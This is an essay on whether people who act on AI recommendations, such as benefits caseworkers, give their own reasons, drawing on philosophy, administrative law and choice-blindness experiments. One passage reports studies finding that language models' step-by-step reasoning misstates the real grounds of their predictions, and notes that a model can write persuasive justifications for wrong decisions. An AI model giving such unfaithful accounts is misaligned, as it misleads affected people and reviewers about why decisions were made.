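# Whether people acting on AI advice can give genuine reasons for their decisions

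## What it means to give a reason, and who has to

People who hold public office, practise a profession or run a company often have to explain their decisions to the people they affect. A benefits office tells a claimant why it rejected the claim, a judge writes a judgment, a doctor explains why she recommends an operation, and a lender tells an applicant why it refused the loan. In a growing share of these settings, an AI system reviews the case first and recommends a decision, which the person in charge can accept, change or overrule. Many systems also attach an AI-supplied rationale, a justification that the system has written or computed. The person who signs can therefore send out a well-argued explanation without having worked through the case. Whether that explanation gives the person's own reasons depends partly on how they handled the case and partly on what we mean by a reason.

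In a hypothetical case, a woman claims housing benefit and the office's AI system recommends refusal. The caseworker refuses the claim and writes to her that "declared income is inconsistent". Even if that is true and a good ground for refusing, it may not be why the caseworker refused.

### Reasons, causes and afterthoughts

Philosophers of action mostly start by distinguishing justifying reasons from motivating reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains. A justifying reason, which philosophers usually call "normative", is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whoever thought of it. A motivating reason is the consideration on which a person actually based the decision. One consideration can be both. If a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, that fact both counts in favour of the tax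 and motivates her. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The reduction in obesity would still count in favour of the tax, but it would not be her reason for introducing it.

Agreeing with a reason is also different from acting on it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone who vacuums early in the morning sees two reasons to do it then. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She can recognise both reasons and act on only one. So a caseworker who sincerely agrees that inconsistent income is a ground for refusal has not yet said that it was her reason for refusing.

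Some things cause a decision without being reasons of either sort. Tiredness or a long queue can make a caseworker quicker to refuse, even though she never weighed them. The system's recommendation can be a mere cause like these, or it can involve a reason. If she accepted it because she knows the system is reliable, then that reliability was her motivating reason. She was showing deference, which means accepting a conclusion because its source is reliable, without judging the underlying grounds. If the "refuse" button was already highlighted and she just pressed it, the recommendation was a mere cause. Both cases are rubber-stamping, or approving a recommendation without assessing its merits, but only the deferring caseworker has a reason she could report.

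A post hoc rationalization is a justification that someone composes after a decision and that did not lead to the decision. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes rationalization as the opposite of rational action. Instead of working out what to do from her beliefs and desires, a person starts from what she has done and works out the beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *A Theory of Rationalization*, proposes a stricter definition that requires sincerity. The person believes something, tries to justify it, and comes to accept the justification as her grounds, but the causes of her belief are very different from those grounds. American courts refuse to uphold an agency's decision on a justification that the agency offers only afterwards, whether or not anyone believes it.

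A person confabulates when she sincerely gives a false account of her own reasons. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) prefers to define confabulation by lack of evidence rather than by falsity, because someone with no access to her own motives can be right by luck, but she accepts that most confabulations are false. She imagines three shoppers who each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose the brightest. Sylvia believed that her pair was the brightest and took it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate although her belief is false. The position of the stockings influenced Roberto without his knowing it, so he confabulates, as people have done in laboratory studies. Position influenced Swati too, but she takes "why?" as a request for a good reason to choose that pair, and gives one.

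A caseworker filling in a box marked "reasons for decision" can easily be in Swati's position. She thinks the office wants a justification, and she is neither lying nor deceiving herself. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which picks out the main factors that led to a decision, from a justification, which shows why the decision was right. Legal reason-giving includes both, which encourages her to read the box as she does.

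Cushman adds that people often come to adopt the reasons they have made up. After writing "declared income is inconsistent" to explain one refusal, the caseworker may start looking for discrepancies, and may refuse the next claimant for that reason. Cushman thinks this helps on average, because instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information that deliberate reasoning can then draw on. With AI recommendations, the benefit would depend on the system, because a caseworker who learns what to look for by explaining a faulty system's refusals will adopt its faults.

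### Three standards for one letter

Whether the letter gives genuine reasons depends on the standard. Under the causal standard, a stated reason is genuine only if it led the person to make the decision. Under the endorsement standard, it is genuine if the person understands it, accepts it and would decide differently if it proved false. Under the justification standard, a stated reason suffices if it supports the decision, whatever its origin.

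In the easy case, the caseworker sees in the file that the claimant declared £900 a month but her bank statements show an income of £1,400, and refuses the claim because the figures differ. The caseworker would have granted it if they had matched. The refusal letter therefore meets every condition for giving a genuine reason.

Now suppose she accepts the recommendation with a click. When the template asks for a reason, she goes back to the file, finds the gap between £900 and £1,400, and writes it down. The gap is real and the rules make it a ground for refusal, so the letter meets the justification standard. It fails the causal standard because she refused the claim before she knew of the gap. Whether she endorses the reason depends on whether she would have granted the claim if someone had disproved the inconsistency. Say the claimant could show that the extra £500 was a friend repaying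 a loan. If the caseworker would then have reversed the refusal, she endorses her stated reason, even though she found it after deciding. She does not endorse it if she would have looked for another ground because the system had recommended refusal.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on a test of the same form from work on how people keep meaningful control over machines. A system tracks a reason if a change in the reason would have changed what the system did. The test also applies to officials, but it can mislead if the recommendation changes along with the reason. Had the incomes matched from the start, the system might never have recommended refusal, and a caseworker who approves every recommendation would have granted the claim. Her decisions would follow the facts about income even if she never looked at them. The test therefore has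 to keep the recommendation fixed and change only what the caseworker learns about the income.

The causal and endorsement standards can also diverge in the other direction. Suppose the income discrepancy did lead the caseworker to refuse, but she had also noticed an address that looked wrong and would have refused on that alone. Her letter truthfully states why she refused, but it is of little use to the claimant, who can clear up the income and still get nothing. A reason can also be entirely the caseworker's own and still be bad. If she compared a monthly figure with a yearly one, the supposed inconsistency led her to refuse, and she would have changed her mind on seeing the mistake, but the inconsistency never supported the refusal.

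None of the standards rules a reason out because it came from a machine. If the system attached the sentence "declared income is inconsistent" to its recommendation, and the caseworker checked the statements and found it convincing, it persuaded her as a colleague's remark might. The case is weaker if she copied the sentence on trust. Some philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey hold that a fact can guide only someone who knows it, so a bettor who backs the winning horse on a hunch is just lucky, though others disagree. A caseworker who copies the sentence relies on the system for both the verdict and the explanation, and a sound verdict can come with a false explanation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite work by Turpin and co-authors in which language models' step-by-step reasoning systematically misrepresented the real reason for their predictions.

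### Who owes reasons, and what for

A duty to give reasons is a legal or professional obligation to explain a decision to the people it affects or to a reviewer. Many such duties come from administrative law. England and Wales have no general duty, according to Sarid and Ben-Zvi's *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), but statutes often impose one where officials decide about individuals, and judges increasingly expect reasons unless withholding them is properly justified. American judges ask whether an agency considered the relevant factors. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), a dispute over a citizenship question in the census, the Chief Justice wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications". In EU law the duty exists so that individuals can challenge decisions and courts can review them. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* finds this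 duty a useful starting point for EU bodies that rely on AI, but one that leaves several matters unclear. In medicine, a doctor must explain a treatment to obtain the patient's informed consent. Company directors have a less direct obligation to give reasons. They owe duties of care to the company, and may have to explain how they reached a decision when shareholders or a court question it.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find four purposes behind the legal practice of giving reasons, and not all of them need the same standard. One purpose is to make decisions better and more just. A person who expects to explain herself takes more care, goes more slowly and leans towards decisions she can defend. This can only happen while she is still deciding, so this purpose needs the causal standard. A decision can meet that standard even if the idea came from an AI. If a caseworker treats the recommendation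 as provisional and would drop it if she found no ground for it, then looking for a ground is part of deciding.

Due process concerns what the claimant needs from a reason. If she knows the reason, she can prepare a rebuttal, judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and put a record before a reviewer. She wants contestability, the ability to challenge a decision effectively and have it genuinely reconsidered, and that requires the endorsement standard. If she collects bank statements to answer the stated reason, her effort is wasted if answering it would change nothing. The order in which the caseworker's thoughts occurred matters less to her. The justification standard may be enough for a judge who checks only whether the stated ground is lawful and supported by evidence.

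Giving reasons can recognise the agency of both the claimant and the caseworker. It treats the claimant as someone who can understand and argue, whereas unreasoned coercion, in the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's words, "denies our moral agency". The caseworker exercises her own agency when she acts on reasons. Only the causal standard is enough for the caseworker, because a justification she finds later does not turn the earlier click into an exercise of judgement. Endorsement is probably the minimum for the claimant, because giving her a reason that nobody in the office would stand by shows her no respect, however well it is written.

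Reasons also strengthen the decision-maker's authority. People accept a refusal more readily when it comes with reasons, and published reasons guide later cases. For this purpose the justification standard is enough, at least until the public learns how the office produces its letters. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that machine explanations serve this purpose well and the others badly, which alarms them because a language model can write a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) makes the argument at greater length, attributing the problem to the fact that lawyers designed reason-giving for human decision-makers, who feel social pressure that a model does not. Putting a caseworker between the system and the claimant solves the problem only to the extent that she, and not the system, makes the decision.

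### The person who can be asked

Some proposals for making AI safe rely on a similar arrangement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability of answers to questions and has no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for such a predictor. A system that only answers questions leaves someone else to act on the answers. If that is a person, others can ask her why she acted, object to the reason she gives and hold her to it in later decisions.

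Baum and colleagues show why this is worth having. A manager can delegate to a human subordinate because they share training and a workplace, and the manager can ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. A conversation with an AI agent is not guaranteed to change how it is disposed to act. But the human subordinate's advantage lies in her answers. If the caseworker approved the refusal without looking and then copied the system's paragraph, anyone who questions her is indirectly questioning the system, and she may know less about the case than the paragraph contains.

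*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI, uses the term "explainer-of-record" for workers who had to account to customers for decisions they had not made. One worker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance events or natural disasters. Their experience suggested that the system had missed the customer's circumstances, but the system gave them few ways to record the exception or change the recommendation.

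A person's power to reject AI advice matters as well as her ability to explain her decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the quality of a decision depends on whether the person adopted the recommendation by judgement or by reflex, and whether she could in fact have overridden it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) similarly argues that whoever authorises a company's decision needs to see the relevant uncertainty and have a real chance to refuse, because a record can identify who signed without explaining the grounds they accepted. It does not expect executives to reconstruct every operation of a model, which would be neither feasible nor very informative.

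An adviser without goals may be safer than an agent even if the people it advises explain themselves badly, because they can still stop and the adviser has no plan of its own to carry out. Baum and colleagues' own account of responsibility also provides a fallback. It makes people answerable for an AI agent, regardless of fault, because they had the chance to take precautions beforehand. Applied to the benefits office, this would give the claimant someone to ask why the office uses this system under these rules, but it would not tell her why the office refused her.

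### What public bodies can still explain

Sarid and Ben-Zvi ask what happens to public life when refusals without an intelligible reason become common. They are concerned with inscrutable algorithms, whose predictions nobody can independently verify when they receive them. This excludes face recognition, which an official can check against the photograph, and models that show how they reached a result. A refusal that rests on an inscrutable prediction leaves the claimant with something she cannot understand, and such cases may add up. The sociologist Max Weber held that modern people live in a disenchanted world, in which they may not understand the conditions they live under but are confident that they could find out. Giving reasons for official decisions brought that confidence into government. If enough decisions on visas, benefits and bail depend on inscrutable predictions, there is less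 that anyone can explain in human terms, and people experience the state as a force they do not understand. Sarid and Ben-Zvi call this re-enchantment, though of an odd kind, because it comes from calculation rather than magic. They present it as a danger rather than a forecast, and they accept that better predictions may be worth it.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that publishing how the algorithm works in general would not supply the missing reason. They imagine a caseworker who refuses a benefit and, when the claimant asks why, explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she guards against bias. Even if all of this is true, the claimant still does not know why her own claim was refused.

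The office could instead tell the claimant honestly that the system recommended refusal and is usually right. If the caseworker defers to the system, this explanation meets the causal standard. It gives what philosophers call a second-order reason, a reason for acting or not acting on other reasons. Agencies may sometimes rely on such reasons, for instance when they have to move quickly and the facts leave several options open. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that the decision here still depends on the facts, because particular features of the claimant's case drive the prediction, and the office acts on them without disclosing them. That seems right where a person would recognise those features as grounds, such as a gap in declared income. It is less clear what the office should disclose when the prediction comes from many weak correlations, none of which would mean anything to the claimant.

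Their 2023 article is about systems that return a prediction without reasons. A language model can return a paragraph along with its prediction, so the caseworker now has something to write. The shrinking that worried them could now go unnoticed, because every letter would still contain a reason.

Critics also argue that machines are no worse than human minds, which are black boxes too. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that courts want motivating reasons, which people can normally give, rather than an account of what their neurons did. People do sometimes give false reasons, even unknowingly, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi treat these as mistakes in particular cases, which courts have ways of catching. An American court, for example, can look behind the official record if there is a strong showing of bad faith. However, that check would miss a caseworker who unknowingly made up a reason, because she would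 not be acting in bad faith. Their reply therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people usually know what motivated them, which psychologists have tested.

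## Experiments in which people explain choices they did not make

### Identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, set out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it. In a fuller account the next year, Wilson and Nisbett reported that most of the shoppers had praised the knit, weave, sheerness or workmanship.

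Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behaviour by reporting what would plausibly make someone act that way, rather than by looking inward. In another of their studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description believed it had added to the impact. Readers who had not seen it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Because the two groups' answers were so similar, both were probably drawing on the same common assumptions.

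On this view, people are right about their reasons when the real cause is also the obvious one. A caseworker who refused a claim because the income figures differed would correctly give that as her reason, but she would give the same reason if something less obvious had caused her decision.

The stockings study proves less than people often suppose. In *Unconscious influences on decision making: A critical review*, Newell and Shanks (2014) found that it fails one of their criteria for testing awareness, because the interviewer may have asked about the wrong thing. Suppose a shopper looks from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. She will tend to end up with a pair on the right, but if she denies choosing it for its position, she will be telling the truth. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suspected a habit of this kind. Like Sylvia in Bortolotti's example,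 she may also be wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical readings of the study are wrong about what the shoppers should have been introspecting about. Since the pairs were identical, nobody can distinguish this shopper from one who made up her reason afterwards.

### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

A clearer test needs people to give an explanation that cannot be true of their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get such explanations. The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the face she found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card, showing the other face, behind each photograph. He laid the photographs face down and slid the card hidden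 behind her choice across the table, covering the photograph she had chosen with his sleeve. The participant picked up the face she had rejected, and he asked her why she had chosen it.

Each of 120 people judged 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped three of the pairs. Some people had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had no time limit. The researchers excluded two people who noticed the trick because it was performed clumsily. The rest noticed only 46 of 354 swaps on the spot, or 13 per cent. Including every swap that people later claimed to have noticed raised the total to at most 26 per cent. People with unlimited time noticed somewhat more swaps, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked those who had noticed nothing whether they would notice such a swap, and 84 per cent said they would. Johansson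 and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness".

The participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not swapped. Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found both sets of explanations equally detailed, emotional and confident. People were no more likely to be unable to explain their choice after a swap. They questioned their own motives a little more often, but only in 5 per cent of their explanations. Some explanations could only refer to the face the person had not chosen, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. Others referred to the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph. Many, such as "she has a nice face", would have fitted either.

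Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also confabulate when they explain choices they did make, since these explanations look so similar to those for choices they did not make. The similarity does not establish this, because a true account can be as fluent as a false one. But it does suggest that readers, including anyone who has to review refusal letters, cannot rely on detail or confidence to judge whether an explanation is true.

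Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions instead of taste in faces, which people do not usually expect to defend. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. About half judged general principles, and the others judged current issues, such as whether governments should monitor emails to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the state should forbid surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed that the state should permit it. The experimenter then asked the participant to explain the answer.

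Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, usually assuming they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued at least once for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters agreed on which side they were taking. Their arguments also matched the strength of the reversed answer, so someone who had apparently agreed only mildly gave a mild defence. People were more likely to correct an extreme answer than a moderate one, but they still accepted almost a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale.

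### Do people really fail to notice?

Nothing important depended on these answers, and people might pay more attention when something does. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, had 98 people put together imaginary pension portfolios and then replaced one of the funds they had chosen. Participants noticed at most 37.2 per cent of the replacements. But when people missed the change, 62 per cent of their explanations were consistent with their original preferences and only 20 per cent implied a significant shift. This result is less troubling than the moral survey, because someone can overlook one changed fund and still describe truthfully what she wanted from a pension.

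*This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) describes a field study in which pedestrians picked someone out of a line-up and researchers then showed them a different member as their choice. Of these pedestrians, 68.3 per cent did not report the change at the time and 39.8 per cent did not report it even afterwards. Those who had identified the right person were more likely to report it later. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that young people were no less prone to choice blindness when the choice concerned them personally. These results suggest that choice blindness is not limited to trivial choices, but neither study involved a decision with real consequences.

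The participants were students, passers-by and other volunteers rather than professionals judging cases in their own field. Knowledge seems to help. Financially sophisticated people noticed more of the changes to their pensions, and politically active people were better at spotting reversed answers on current issues than on abstract principles. An experienced caseworker might therefore do better than the volunteers, though she also handles many more cases and may remember each one less well.

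Other researchers have replicated the basic effect. Before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017) adapted a Swedish study of political opinions. In Buenos Aires, 56 people did not notice 60 per cent of the 131 answers that the researchers had reversed. In an online version, participants let 55 per cent of 4,848 reversed answers stand. They were less confident in those answers than in their real ones, which suggests that they sensed a problem without correcting it.

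People may also notice the swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) points out that they may be reluctant to accuse an experimenter of trickery, may not care which picture they got, or may trust the card in their hand over their own memory. The researchers tested 64 people on a computer, without sleight of hand, and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not people reported the swap. Participants also failed to report some swaps they had detected.

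This is good evidence that the original detection rates were too low. It is weaker evidence that everyone knew what had happened, because a person's pupils can widen in response to something they have not consciously recognised. In the first of the two experiments, only 11 people provided data on swaps that they never reported. Hall and colleagues had also tried to make corrections easy in the moral survey by telling people to take their time and that nobody would judge their views. They report that people who had missed the reversals were visibly surprised to learn of them.

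Some participants were probably confabulating, and others were probably just going along with the experimenter. Someone who notices the swap and explains the choice anyway is not confabulating, because she knows she did not act on the reason she gives. Her explanation still fails the causal standard.

### What people can report accurately

The way an interviewer asks also matters. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students. After two of the three swapped choices, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked why the student had chosen it, as in the original. After the remaining swapped choice, he left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. He asked her to return to the moment when she saw the two faces, hear his question again, and describe what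 she looked at first and what happened next. He never asked "why", which the researchers believed leads people to justify themselves, and he avoided suggesting anything about the faces. The student then turned over the photograph.

Students detected 80 per cent of the swaps after an interview and 33 per cent without one, even though the interviews gave them much more time to forget. One weakness is that the interviewer had swapped the cards himself and knew which face the student was about to see. The researchers replied that transcripts would reveal any hints about the faces, but these would not show his tone or expression.

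Petitmengin and colleagues also concluded that the students had reliably described how they chose, but the detection rate does not establish this. The interviewer repeatedly asked students to recall the pictures, and the researchers credit this for the improvement. A student who remembers which woman she picked may still be wrong about what attracted her. The experiment does show that many people in the ordinary version retained a memory of their choice but looked at the photograph in front of them and explained that instead.

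Recent work suggests that people have more insight into more deliberate choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants in total. In some of them, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers correlated each person's reported weights with the weights that best explained that person's choices. The correlation, where 1 would mean a perfect match, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, though they were about twice as likely to report a shortcut if they had used it than if they had not.

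Morris and colleagues also compared participants with observers, and a similar comparison had counted against the readers of *Rabbit, Run*. They showed the observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurately guessing how the participant had made those choices. The participants knew more about their own choices than the observers did, so they were probably not relying only on common assumptions.

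These findings are compatible. The people choosing homes had a list of considerations in front of them and knew roughly which ones they cared about, whereas nobody would list the position of a pair of stockings as a consideration. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's assumption that officials normally know their motivating reasons is therefore fairly safe when a caseworker has compared the income figures with the rules, but much less safe when she has been influenced by something she would not think of as a reason.

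### When a made-up reason takes hold

Confabulated reasons can still be useful if, as Cushman argues, they put into words what a person's habits and instincts have picked up. Suppose someone takes the long way home because a street makes her uneasy. If she then tells herself that the street is dangerous, she may be inventing a belief that played no part in her choice, but the belief may be true, and she can use it to plan other journeys. Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction because it misdescribes how a person decided but can improve their later reasoning.

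The defence depends on what caused the behaviour. The uneasy walker took her detour because of something she had picked up about the street. A participant shown a swapped photograph has it only because the experimenter switched it, so if she infers her taste in faces from it, she is relying on misleading evidence.

Bortolotti defends confabulation more modestly. People who confabulate usually lack the information to give a better explanation, so they would otherwise have to give none. Offering one helps them keep a sense of themselves as competent and largely coherent agents. She also acknowledges that a badly grounded explanation can lead people to adopt further badly grounded beliefs. Her defence is weaker in an office that records when a caseworker opened the file and when she approved the refusal, because those records can supply some of the information the caseworker lacks.

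People seem to adopt the choices that experimenters attribute to them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked participants to choose between the same pairs of faces a second time, and found that they were now more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that earlier studies had found a stronger preference for the swapped-in option within seconds. Conversely, in Vogel, Hall and colleagues' *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), people who reached an outcome they wanted through an incorrect action confidently rejected it, and this also changed their later preferences. These results suggest that people learn what they like partly from what they believe they have chosen.

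This later commitment is not enough to meet the endorsement standard. Suppose a participant explains a swapped choice by praising the woman's dark hair, and chooses the same woman again a week later. The participant understands and accepts her own reason. But if the hair turned out to be a wig, she might well keep her choice and praise the eyes instead, because she now thinks of this as the face she prefers. Her second choice shows that she is committed to this preference, but the experiments did not test whether the preference depends on the reason she gave.

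The Argentine study comes closer to such a test. The researchers reversed some of the participants' answers about policy, then told them that their opinions put them nearer to the candidate they opposed. None of the people interviewed in person changed their intended vote, although the Swedish experiment had shifted voting intentions. Some explained that the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs. They may have been right, since nobody had asked them which policies decided their vote. But a caseworker who upheld a refusal after the claimant disproved its stated ground, and said that this ground had not been the real reason, would not be endorsing it.

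### Someone who knows she had advice

The participants in these experiments wrongly believed that they had chosen what they were explaining. A caseworker who receives a recommendation to refuse a claim knows that it came from a system, and if she approves it, she really has refused the claim. She can also say that she followed advice, which someone holding a swapped photograph could not. We therefore cannot use the detection rates to estimate how often officials would overlook a wrong recommendation.

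Petitmengin's interviews would help her only if she had formed a view of her own. If she read the file first and was inclined to grant the claim, careful questions might help her recall that judgement. But if she saw the word "refuse" before anything else, she may have no earlier judgement to recall.

People acting on AI advice are likely to find it similarly easy to explain a conclusion they did not reach. Participants in the experiments did so with only a photograph to draw on, and a benefits file contains far more material from which to build a case.

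The caseworker also cannot tell how much the advice influenced her just from knowing that there was an adviser. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which 60 students estimated how people had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some students first learned how one person had behaved. This information strongly affected some of the estimates and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree each time. Nisbett and Wilson also cite research by Latané and Darley, who found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The participants knew that the others were there but insisted that this had made no difference, however the researchers put the question.

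A caseworker could therefore say in good faith that she considered the recommendation but based her decision on the income figures, and be mistaken. Her own account cannot establish whether the recommendation influenced her. That would require comparing decisions on the same files with and without the recommendation, as experiments with AI advice do.

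## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

### Advice that people think made no difference

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether people notice the effect of advice by giving different participants opposite advice on the same question. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others against it. They showed each participant one of six answers, three from each side, with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger in front of it.

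The advice changed people's judgments in both versions. Most people normally object to pushing the stranger, but in the bridge version the majority view depended on which advice participants had read. Telling participants that the advice came from a moral advisor instead of ChatGPT made almost no difference.

When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80 per cent said yes. That figure could be accurate, because the advice may have swayed only a minority. Better evidence comes from the judgments participants thought they would have made without advice. Participants were randomly assigned their advice, so if they could discount its effect, these imagined judgments should have been about the same in each group. They still differed according to the advice, and in three of four comparisons the difference was no smaller than in the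 actual judgments. Participants were more likely to think that advice had swayed other people, since only 67 per cent thought that others would have judged the same without it.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants, because the rest could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. The result therefore applies to people who took in the advice, as an official who has to accept or reject a recommendation presumably does. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's. It did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant.

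These findings make the endorsement standard harder to apply. The trolley participants were poor at saying what they would have decided in other circumstances, so asking a caseworker whether she would drop a refusal if her stated reason proved false may not produce a reliable answer. A reviewer would learn more by giving her evidence against that reason and seeing what she does.

Krügel and colleagues could show that advice had influenced a group, but not which members it had influenced. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, measured the change in each person. They had 278 people rate four Amazon products after reading the product description, then again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and after reading a set of actual reviews, in either order. On a five-point scale, the summary shifted people's attitudes in its own direction by an average of 0.64 points.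 Its effect was more than twice as large on people who saw it before the reviews as on those who saw it afterwards, whereas the reviews had a similar effect in either position.

Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Wang and colleagues suggest that people underestimate their reliance on AI. That is plausible, but someone can be right that a summary was unhelpful and still be swayed by it because she read it first. The effect of order matters more for a benefits office, where a caseworker who opens a file and sees the recommendation at the top is like the shoppers who read the summary first.

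### A machine that gives its grounds

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues compared the influence of an AI adviser with the pressure of a human group. In their Moscow experiment, 165 people in four groups answered 18 moral dilemmas. The first group answered without any outside influence. The second answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer. The third heard a synthetic voice give an answer, and the fourth heard the voice add a sentence or two of moral philosophy. Participants believed the voice was an autonomous AI, but a researcher was playing recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that most people would normally reject.

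Lower scores meant more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The first two scores did not differ significantly, but both differed from the third. This indicates that giving reasons made the AI more persuasive, though with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the human group and the AI that gave reasons.

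Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. On the video call, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so people were often going along with the others in public. With the reasoning AI, only 2.6 per cent differed. Venerina and colleagues conclude that these participants had really changed their minds, and suggest that the change may last. The forms support the first claim, but people filled them in during the same session, so they cannot show whether the change lasted.

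Venerina and colleagues also report that people who heard the AI's reasons were more satisfied with their own answers than the other groups, though ratings of mental effort and mood did not differ between the groups. In an interview afterwards, one participant agreed that the AI had given something of a hint but added, "I felt that the authorship was mine." The participant may have been right, since a reason can be someone's own even if a machine suggested it. But the researchers had chosen the answers in advance and included the philosophy to support them.

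Whether advice needs reasons to be effective is not settled. In a follow-up to the trolley experiment, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the chatbot's advice influenced people whether or not it included an argument. The Moscow results may have differed because people there heard answers that went against common moral views. Those who heard no reasons often dismissed the AI as badly trained. People probably want an argument before accepting a surprising recommendation, but a caseworker who already half expects to refuse may accept advice to do so without one.

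### Writing that starts from a suggestion

Officials often have to write their reasons down, and writing assistants can influence what they write. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. The researchers set up an assistant to favour one side and suggest a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. They interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions to them, and analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment that used GPT-3, a much older language model.

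The writers said they began by recalling their own experiences, but once suggestions appeared, they were mostly deciding whether they agreed with them. They often accepted a sentence because it was not wrong, even if they would not have thought of it. One writer who had planned to focus on the benefits of social media ended up writing about fake news and harassment. Another said the suggestions had no influence, because he or she had rejected some of them. This overlooks that writers could choose only among the ideas the assistant offered.

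After accepting a sentence, writers often added personal examples to support it. One explained that, having accepted a generic sentence, "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it." Bhat and colleagues call this "post-hoc personalization", and here it comes close to post hoc rationalization. The example is true and the writer's own, but the writer looked for it after accepting the claim. A reader of the finished text would assume that the experience had led to the opinion.

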